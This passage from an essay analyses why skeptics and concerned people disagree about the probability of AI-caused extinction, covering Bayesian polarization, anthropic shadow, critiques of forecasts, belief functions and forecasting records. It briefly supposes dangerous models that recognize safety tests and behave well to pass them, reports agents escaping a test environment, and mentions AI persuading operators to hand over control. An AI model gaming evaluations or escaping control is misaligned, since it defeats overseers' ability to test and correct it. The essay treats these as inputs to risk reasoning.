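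Acemoglu and colleagues qualify this result by showing that when the doubts are small enough, the two people's beliefs are close together for long periods before they separate. In one class of models, agreement survives if the probabilities someone assigns to surprising signal frequencies fall off exponentially, as in a normal distribution, but can fail if they fall off more slowly. The AI dispute hardly resembles the limiting case, since the data are few and people's doubts about what they mean are large.

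People can agree about what evidence they will see while disagreeing about the underlying facts. Someone skeptical of extinction risk and someone concerned about it might come to predict that the same number of models will pass next year's safety tests, and still disagree about whether passing has anything to do with extinction.

Reasonable people might even move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. In an example from *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014), Alice and Bob see that white is winning an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger. Neither has reasoned badly. The paper shows that this can happen to people who agree about how an observation depends on its causes, provided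 that a third factor, such as who is playing white, also affects the observation and they hold different beliefs about it. Without such a factor, they must move in the same direction.

In a safety test, the third factor could be whether the model can tell a test from real use. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that AI will cause extinction if a certain model is dangerous and not otherwise. The skeptic and the concerned person agree on the following:

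- A harmless model gets a flawless score half the time and otherwise makes ordinary mistakes.
- A dangerous model that doesn't recognize the test gets a flawless score 10% of the time.
- A dangerous model that recognizes the test always gets a flawless score.

They disagree only about how likely a dangerous model would be to recognize the test. The skeptic says 10% and the concerned person says 90%. For the skeptic, then, a dangerous model would get a flawless score with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the likelihood ratio of a flawless score is 0.19/0.5 = 0.38. The concerned person's figures are 0.91 and 1.82. The model's good behavior reassures the skeptic and alarms the concerned person:

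| | Skeptic | Concerned person | Ratio of probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | 0.1% | 25% | 250 |
| After a flawless score | 0.04% | 38% | about 990 |
| After a flawed score | 0.16% | 5.7% | 35 |

A flawed score instead brings the skeptic and the concerned person closer together. It slightly worries the skeptic, who expects dangerous models to give themselves away, and greatly reassures the concerned person, who thinks a dangerous model would probably have passed. Jern and colleagues found more generally that any arrangement of causes that lets two people's beliefs diverge in some cases also lets them converge in others.

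With these numbers, a flawless score is reassuring to anyone who puts the chance that a dangerous model would recognize the test below about 44%, and alarming to anyone who puts it higher. If researchers could establish whether a dangerous model would recognize the test, the two people would interpret the score the same way, and their odds would differ by a factor of 333, as they did before the test. Settling what a test means can remove the disagreement added by misreading or suspicion, but the disagreement due to different priors remains.

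This kind of reasoning is easy to abuse, because a sufficiently suspicious person can explain away any good result. Bayes' rule limits this somewhat. If a flawless score makes the concerned person more worried, a flawed one has to make them less worried, as it does in the table. Anyone who knows in advance that they will be more worried whatever the model does is not following the rule. Dorst believes that people polarize predictably and can do so rationally, but has to reject the standard Bayesian assumptions to defend this.

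It is hard to say how often real disagreements work like the chess game. In a 1991 experiment by Scott Plous, which Jern and colleagues discuss, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical accounts of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents more certain that it was not. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns to happen and be contained, while the opponents saw any breakdown as a sign that a plant was unsafe. They claim only that the experiment can't rule out this explanation. When they simulated networks of this kind with randomly chosen probabilities, beliefs diverged in between about 5% and 12% of trials. People could interpret an AI accident that engineers contained in time in the same two ways.

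Sometimes people react differently to a finding because one of them had already taken it into account. Suppose the concerned person's 25% already reflects an alarming result that the skeptic has never heard of. If the result has a likelihood ratio of about 26, learning of it takes the skeptic from 0.1% to 2.5%, within a factor of ten of the concerned person, whose estimate stays the same. Reassuring findings can also narrow the gap this way. If only the concerned person had missed a finding with a likelihood ratio of 1/33, learning of it would take them from 25% to 1%, ten times the skeptic's estimate. Estimates can converge this way only while the two sides still have something to learn from each other. Some people may well be in that position, since only about a fifth of the AI experts in Severin Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence.

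### Why nobody will observe the outcome

Extinction itself would be the most decisive evidence, but nobody would be alive to revise their estimate. However great the danger, anyone who looks back at history will find that humanity has survived so far. This is an observation selection effect, in which observers' own existence limits what they can observe.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that such effects make people underestimate some lethal risks. Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and humans had a 10% chance of surviving it. In half of all possible histories it never happens, in 5% it happens and humans survive, and in 45% no humans are left to study the record. Only one in eleven of the histories with survivors contains the catastrophe, so survivors who estimated its probability from that frequency would get 9% instead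 of 50%. If nobody could survive an event, the record would never show it, however high the risk was. The paper is mainly about natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate largely from traces on Earth.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the claim that unobservable catastrophes distort estimates from the historical record as survivorship bias would. A forum post, *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, gives a Cold War example in which humanity had a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction if the underlying risk was high and a 90% chance if it was low, with the two equally likely beforehand. Survival is then 90 times as probable if the risk was low, so survivors should put the chance that it was high at only about 1.1%. The calculation uses the self-sampling assumption, under which people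 reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist.

The post's conclusion is consistent with the arithmetic of the 50% example. Survivors will find too few lethal catastrophes in their past, but their survival is still some evidence that the risk was low. Survival is more probable under low risk than under high risk, even though every survivor observes it.

This dispute makes little practical difference for AI, because there is no long record to interpret and survival is weak evidence even if it counts in full. If the concerned person spreads the 25% evenly over the years until 2100, ten safe years would favor the skeptic by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.04. They would be even weaker evidence if most of the danger comes later, from systems not yet built.

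Observation selection hides only extinction itself, so people can still observe test results, accidents, failures of control and disasters that some people survive. Survivors can only ever find the outcome itself reassuring, and if the skeptic and the concerned person interpret their survival identically, their odds stay a factor of 333 apart. Any shared evidence strong enough to bring the two within a factor of ten of each other would have to come from events that leave people alive to study them.

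## Is there a sound basis for any number?

A skeptic who starts at 0.1% and a concerned person who starts at 25% can interpret the same evidence in the same way and still reach very different estimates. Better support for one of those starting points would help resolve the disagreement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no current estimate has enough support for a government to act on it.

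Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before acting. A government has a particular duty to ask, because it must justify its restrictions to the people they affect, such as companies that would have to stop releasing their models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a skeptic in only three ways: by counting how often similar events have happened, by calculating from a theory they both trust, or by asking the skeptic to rely on the forecaster's judgment. They argue that all three fail for extinction by AI. They don't object to such forecasts as academic research or as a guide to private decisions.

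### Past frequencies

To estimate how often something will happen, forecasters look at a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate for car accidents might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it counts. Political events are harder to estimate this way. Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, discusses whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had done so by 2015, but a forecaster could look instead at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

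Extinction by AI is much further from any precedent. People have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

They also concede that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and critics have built on this. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, compares AI with nuclear war. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, so past frequencies are little help in predicting the next, but people still have to judge whether a military move would make nuclear use more likely. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, also reports that its community put the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December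 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions that it would not happen. This is a good result for judgment without an obvious reference class, but countries have invaded their neighbors many times, and the forecasters could follow Russian troop movements.

A more serious problem is that different reference classes give very different answers. If an event has not happened in n trials, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that it happens in the next one at 1/(n+2). Someone who counts ten past technologies as important as AI, none of which killed everyone, gets 1/12, or about 8%. Someone who counts a thousand inventions gets about 0.1%. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 80, even though both people have counted correctly. A third person might instead count encounters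 between societies with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, which would suggest a much higher risk of disaster.

Past cases therefore offer some support to both the skeptic and the concerned person. Each at least has a reason that the other can examine, but the past cases don't show which ones to count.

### Theory

No human has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can still estimate how likely one is. They have observed thousands of small impacts and measured how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. They extend this relationship to impacts too large and rare for anyone to have recorded. They then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the result because an asteroid is a purely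 physical system.

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk from AI have no basis comparable to the physics of asteroids. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming it needs about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much shakier than asteroid physics, and even a correct figure would not show whether humans would lose control.

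Small asteroids can help us estimate the risk from large ones because both obey the same physics. AI has had minor failures too. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. But nobody has found a law that relates the number of minor escapes by today's systems to the chance of a fatal one by systems that don't exist yet.

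An incomplete theory can still exclude some numbers. Someone who gives only a 5% chance that AI able to overpower humanity will exist by 2040 cannot consistently put extinction through such AI by 2040 above 5%. Setting a minimum is harder, because it requires a minimum for every step on the way to extinction. Suppose extinction requires three steps, and reasonable people can say only that each has a probability between 10% and 90%, given the steps before it. The product of the three probabilities could then be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%, a range wider than the gap between the skeptic and the concerned person. If research narrowed each step to between 40% and 60%, the product would lie between 6% and 22%, which is within an order of magnitude. So a theory much weaker than the physics of asteroids could be enough, provided people agreed on the steps.

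The theory itself may also be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who advises people to allow for this in their final estimate. They conclude that anyone who follows this advice must be guessing, since no model can calculate the probability of its own failure.

This is true, but it is a bigger problem for very low estimates than for high ones. Suppose someone argues that the risk is one in a million. They allow a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case they would put the risk at 5%. Their overall estimate should then be 0.99 × 0.0001% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.05%, which is 500 times the original figure. The same allowance lowers an estimate of 50% only to 49.6%. The 1% and the 5% are guesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out. But to keep the overall estimate below two in a million, this person would have to put the chance of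 a serious mistake below one in 50,000, and few arguments about future technology deserve that much confidence.

### Judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters who rely on judgment still need frequencies or theory, and are only spared from explaining how they used them. They read the explanations that participants wrote in the 2022 tournament and found few quantitative models, especially of what would happen once powerful AI existed. Some participants imagined AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others imagined it accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or leaving humanity alone because it could find resources in space. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such speculation, but they think a forecaster's is no more credible than anyone else's.

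They also suspect that estimates skew high because of who gives them. Someone who believes AI can change the world is more likely to become an AI researcher, and someone who worries about extinction is more likely to take up forecasting. A good record on other questions could in principle justify trusting an unexplained estimate, but they argue that scoring forecasts cannot detect exaggerated estimates of rare risks.

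Estimates can gain authority without a sound basis. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that this was "not unreasonable". The article complains that journalists barely asked where the number came from and assumed that the people who build AI must know best.

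Hickman replies that people who decline to give a number are still relying on one. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, so she asks by how much. They also want policies that suit a range of estimates, so she asks what the range is. These are fair questions, but a decision doesn't reveal a specific estimate. A government that rejects a precaution shows only that it considers the risk too low to justify it, and might be assuming 0.001% or 2%.

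Hickman's better argument is that numbers let people compare their reasoning. She imagines one person who puts the risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the second gives it an 80% chance. When such an attack happens, the first person raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand, while the second raises theirs only to 10.2%.

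The first person's numbers can't all be right. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening, and extinction has a one in a thousand chance once it does, then the risk before the attack must have been at least one in 100,000, ten times what this person said. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if she had written that someone thought extinction "extremely unlikely" and would become "more worried" after an attack. But the corrected numbers could still be badly wrong.

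### Doubt about low estimates

One reader of the 2024 essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make it worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a note to their essay. They acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. At present, those people rely on high estimates, so high estimates need more scrutiny. If people called for restrictions because the risk was low, low estimates would need the same scrutiny.

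This is a reasonable principle for a liberal democracy, but it gives no reason to think that the risk is low. Someone could accept it and still believe that the risk is 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor treat uncertainty as a reason not to restrict AI, but other people put the burden of proof on the opposite side. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident of surviving would justify urgent research and precautions.

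Low estimates often have no better foundation than high ones. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan ranks extinction by AI alongside aliens landing tomorrow, and blames science fiction for people's fear of it. Science fiction may well explain why people worry, but that isn't evidence of how likely they are to be right, so Kaplan's low estimate still needs support, just as a high one would.

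Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their position much since 2024. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that they "deemphasize probability forecasting", and they recommend separating different kinds of AI progress before projecting any of them into the future. In May 2026, in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they granted that governments may sometimes act before a harm has occurred, but held that this requires a stronger justification. *At a glance*, a guide to their writing, still listed the 2024 essay as foundational in September 2026.

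### Reporting ignorance separately

Someone who agrees that the evidence is thin can still use numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts report their ignorance as a separate number.

Lohn asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three faces visible. One has a star on it and two are blank. There are three sensible answers to a question about the next roll:

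- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? One face certainly has a star, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How far does the evidence leave room for a star? Two faces certainly have no star, which leaves four that might, so the answer is 4/6. This is Plausibility.
- How probable is a star? If the unseen faces resemble the seen ones, the answer is 1/3.

A person rolling an ordinary die knows what is on every face and is uncertain only about the roll. With this die, they also don't know what the die is like. A single probability combines the two kinds of uncertainty, and Lohn thinks ignorance is by far the larger part for AI.

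An expert can divide 100% among support for catastrophe, support against it, and ignorance. Belief is the support for catastrophe, and Plausibility is that support plus the ignorance. For the die, the three shares are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Similarly, if a witness who is 80% reliable names a suspect, the testimony gives 80% support for guilt. The other 20% is ignorance, because an unreliable accusation is no evidence of innocence.

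Lohn applies this to the two groups in the 2023 project, whose medians at the outset were 0.1% and 25%, a factor of 250 apart. In this worked example, they have exactly the same Belief in catastrophe:

| | Support for catastrophe (Belief) | Support against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

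The probability is the support for catastrophe divided by the total support for and against it. That is 0.05/50, or 0.1%, for the skeptics and 0.05/0.2, or 25%, for the concerned group. If these triplets were right, the two groups would agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the case against it is and how much is unknown. Further debate about how AI might kill everyone would then be a waste of time, and the groups should instead examine the skeptics' reasons for expecting safety.

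Lohn claims only that this is mathematically possible, since nobody asked the participants for triplets. Lohn infers from the participants' reasons that the groups probably did differ in Belief. The concerned participants were impressed that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

The example also depends heavily on how Lohn turns a triplet into a probability. The formula leaves out the ignorance, which amounts to assuming that the unknown evidence would divide in the same proportions as the known evidence. Another common method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The skeptics' probability would then be about 25% and the concerned group's about 50%, a twofold gap instead of a 250-fold one. It seems odd for people who call half the question unknown to report a risk of one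 in a thousand, unless they are very confident that the unknown evidence would resemble the known evidence.

The formula has no separate place for people's priors either. According to a footnote in the brief, ignorance acts like a starting probability of 50% in Bayesian terms. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% because technological doom has never happened would have to enter that reason as support against catastrophe. This might usefully force the skeptic to say how strong the reason is, but it would also make a difference in priors look like a difference in evidence.

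### Combining experts

Lohn also shows how to merge the opinions of several experts, but this is a problem for the method because the analyst has to make two choices. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, the analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance or support for safety, and then choose a rule for combining the two opinions.

Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both multiply the experts' numbers, treating the experts as independent witnesses. If each expert's remaining weight supports safety, their joint support is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for safety. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert supports catastrophe and the other supports safety. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest to add to one. A third rule, logarithmic pooling,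 works more like an average and suits experts who have read the same evidence.

| How the analyst treats the experts | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The remainder is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is support for safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is support for safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
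| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The combined Belief ranges from 3% to 32%, more than a factor of ten, although the two experts hardly disagree. When two experts say 15% and 20%, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either estimate, because it treats each expert as independent evidence for safety. Independence is a poor assumption for AI experts, most of whom have read the same papers and each other's arguments.

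Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh on the paradoxes it can lead to. In Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is a concussion, but each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumor. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule gives a 100% probability of a tumor, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has ruled out.

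The numbers that go into the rules are no easier to obtain than probabilities. Lohn says that both methods try to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts may be worse at stating Belief because they have had less practice. The proposal is mainly meant to help people think and communicate about the risk, with accuracy a secondary aim. Lohn found no earlier use of Belief and Plausibility for AI risk, so nobody knows how experts would answer.

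### Holding a range

A simpler way to admit ignorance is to hold a range of probabilities, which philosophers and statisticians call imprecise probabilities. Someone looking at the half-hidden die would say only that the probability of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. In this case the ends of the range equal Belief and Plausibility, but Lohn warns that they can differ once an analyst has combined conflicting expert opinions.

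If a person can say how much more likely some values in the range are than others, their range reduces to a single probability, the weighted average. For example, if someone spreads their confidence evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and 25%, the middle value is 1.6% but the average is 4.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that standard scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the average, even though the middle value may be closer to what we would normally call their true belief. Two forecasters with identical opinions could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of nearly three, if one reports the middle value and the other the average.

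Someone who refuses to assign any weights has to revise every probability in the range by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, as if each belonged to a separate person. The two ends of the range are then like the skeptic and the concerned person, and no amount of evidence changes the ratio between their odds. Someone who is completely open-minded and starts with the whole range from 0% to 100% can never learn anything about the risk this way, because no finite likelihood ratio moves either end.

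Ranges also make agreement too easy. If the skeptic's range is 0.01% to 5% and the concerned person's is 1% to 50%, both ranges include 1% to 5%. Any two people can make their ranges overlap by widening them, without learning anything about AI.

Lohn expects that asking experts separately about the evidence on each side will help to resolve their large disagreements, or at least clarify them. Clarifying them seems much more likely. The answers could show that two people with different estimates accept the same arguments for catastrophe, or that two people who both say 25% mean different things by it. One might think the evidence is extensive and points mostly towards safety, while the other thinks there is hardly any. Researchers could then look for evidence on the points where each pair disagrees, but the questions themselves would not provide it.

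The questions could also lead to a new argument about which number should guide a decision. In Lohn's example, the skeptics and the concerned group share a Belief of 0.05%. Someone opposed to restrictions could cite that figure as proof that there is almost no case for catastrophe. Someone who favors restrictions could cite a Plausibility of 50% or nearly 100%, and Lohn says that such alarming figures might motivate more aggressive policies.

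## Do forecasting records show whose estimate to trust?

People trust a weather service without following its calculations, because its past forecasts have mostly come true. A forecaster who can't derive an estimate of extinction risk from past cases or a theory might still earn trust in the same way. If the most accurate forecasters of other events gave similar estimates of extinction risk, that would be a reason to prefer their estimates over others'.

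The 2022 tournament can be used to check whether forecasting records show whose estimate to trust. Participants answered 172 questions, some with short deadlines. In September 2025, the organizers published an analysis of the 38 questions whose outcomes were already known.

### What happened between 2022 and 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

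The two groups differed more on AI. Both underestimated how fast it would improve, but the superforecasters did so by more:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
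| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The last column gives likelihood ratios in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. The four results clearly aren't independent, since anyone who expected AI to improve quickly would have done well on all four. Counted as a single surprise, they favor the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent.

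This evidence is about the speed of AI progress and bears only indirectly on the risk of extinction. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster put that risk at 1%, so correcting a mistake about timing would have left most superforecasters well below the 10% typical of people concerned about the risk.

The superforecasters also expected less change than the experts in climate technology, and there they were closer to the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A general expectation of slow change seems to have made the superforecasters more accurate on this subject but less accurate on another.

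Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended current trends. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians were no more accurate than the rule that extended current trends.

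The success of the no-change rule, which predicts that things will stay as they are, is a reason to be cautious about relying on forecasting records. Applied to extinction, the rule gives a probability of zero. Its record would be equally good whether the true risk was one in a million or 20%, because the rule has never been tested on anything like extinction.

### Accurate forecasters don't agree about extinction

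The institute also divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on these questions therefore does not help a reader decide whether to side with the skeptics or the concerned.

One side may still be more likely to be right than the other. A score on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill, and questions that depend on the same trend, such as those about AI benchmarks, provide less information than the same number of independent questions. If luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores, a correlation of 0.2 between true skill and estimates of extinction risk would shrink to 0.1 when skill is measured by those scores, and a study of this size would usually fail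 to detect it.

A strong correlation would also have been hard to interpret. If the most accurate participants had given low estimates, they might have understood AI better, or they might have been accurate only because they tend to expect little change and little changed on most of the questions in that period.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including some on which the groups differ more. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in favor of the experts if he does, but only about 1.1 in favor of the superforecasters if he does not.

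### How scoring rules treat rare events

Researchers mostly use two rules to score probability forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast therefore scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, or log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules, and forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

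| Forecast | Brier, no event | Log, no event | Brier, event | Log, event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | almost 0 | 0.000001 | almost 1 | 13.8 |

When a rare event does not happen, the penalties for forecasting 1% and one in a million differ by at most 0.01. When it does happen, the two forecasts still get similar Brier scores, but the log score penalizes the lower one much more heavily. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite log penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

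### Could a record expose exaggerated risks?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic forecasting record could show that someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F reports them exactly, but G never reports anything below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the log score, and on the order of a trillion on the Brier score.

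These numbers are so large mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast different events. Luck then affects the two scores separately and outweighs the small difference in quality. But participants in a tournament usually answer the same questions. F and G would give identical answers, and so get identical scores, whenever the true probability was 1% or more, so only the remaining questions would affect the comparison.

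The following calculation for shared questions uses the log score and starts with questions whose true probabilities, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. It does not come from Narayanan and Kapoor or any other published source.

1. If the event does not happen, G's penalty is larger than F's by about 0.01 − p. This gives F an average advantage of 0.005 per question.
2. If the event happens, F's penalty is larger than G's by ln(0.01/p). Such events are rare, so this costs F an average of only 0.0025 per question.
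3. F's net lead is therefore 0.0025 per question on average, and its standard deviation on a single question is about 0.05.
4. After N questions, F's expected lead is 0.0025N, with a standard deviation of 0.05√N. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations. Solving 0.0025N = 1.645 × 0.05√N gives N ≈ 1,080.

If the true probabilities are instead spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only one question in a hundred separates F from G, so the number needed is 100 times larger. The same steps work for the Brier score:

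| | Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 100% | Same questions, all below 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log score | about 100 million | about 110,000 | about 1,100 |
| Brier score | about a trillion | about 80,000 | about 800 |

The new figures are slightly too low because F's total lead doesn't follow the bell curve used to calculate them. The lead shrinks in a few large drops, one each time a very unlikely event happens. Allowing for this raises the log-score figures to about 140,000 and 1,400.

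We can also detect exaggeration without comparing two forecasters. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events should expect about three of them to happen. If the estimates are right, the chance that none happens is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so if none did, we would have good reason to think that 1% was too high. In general, casting this much doubt on an estimate of p takes about 3/p independent events, all of which fail to happen. That is about a dozen events for an estimate of 25%, 300 for 1% and 3 million for one in a million.

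So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that exaggeration of this kind is undetectable. A few hundred to a few thousand suitable questions could show whether someone's 1% forecasts are really closer to one in ten thousand. But they are right in practice about estimates near one in a million, since nobody will ask millions of independent questions.

Existing records still don't help, because they cover the wrong questions. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified the first superforecasters in tournaments run for the US intelligence community. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) defends that work against the risk analyst Nassim Taleb's criticism of it as a guide to catastrophes. It reports that the forecasters' average Brier scores (lower is better) were 25% to 70% lower than their competitors' on more than 400 questions. But the organizers had deliberately chosen events that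 seemed between 10% and 90% likely. F and G would have given the same answers to all of those questions, so adding more questions like them would not reveal G's mistake.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters work for very rare events. They said there were sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. Two years later, Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that researchers still did not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events.

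If researchers ran such a test, with 1,400 questions about coups in stable countries, failures of large banks and severe earthquakes, a forecaster could do well by looking up how often such things have happened. That skill is of little help with extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody would believe their imagined forecast of an alien landing just because the forecaster had an excellent record of predicting elections. We might learn more from a bad result. If events that someone gave a 1% chance happened only once in ten thousand times across many subjects, it would be reasonable to doubt their 1% for extinction as well.

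### Accuracy over decades

Estimates for 2100 also require foresight over more than seventy years. Few old forecasts are useful for testing whether anyone has it, partly because many were too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy found when it looked at historical examples.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change.

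*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not happen. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
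| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

The specialists on nuclear weapons lost almost no accuracy over 25 years. They gave average probabilities of 71% to 75% to the three countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), while the generalists gave 51% to 54%. The specialists' worst miss was Iran, which they gave 52%. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and both became noticeably less accurate with time.

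The follow-up discusses an explanation by the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks expertise helps most when the causes of an event are fairly regular but not obvious. A nuclear weapons program needs particular technology, money and political motives, while borders change for many different local reasons. Extinction by AI might resemble either case, but there are no past examples of it to study, whereas specialists on nuclear weapons could study several countries that had already built them.

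These results show that some long-range forecasting is possible, which many scholars had doubted. They are much less informative about the size of small risks. The measure in the table depends only on how a forecaster ranks events, so dividing every forecast by 100 would not change the score. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%, so someone who thought 0.1% and someone who thought 4% would both have answered zero. As a result, 65% of all their answers were zero.

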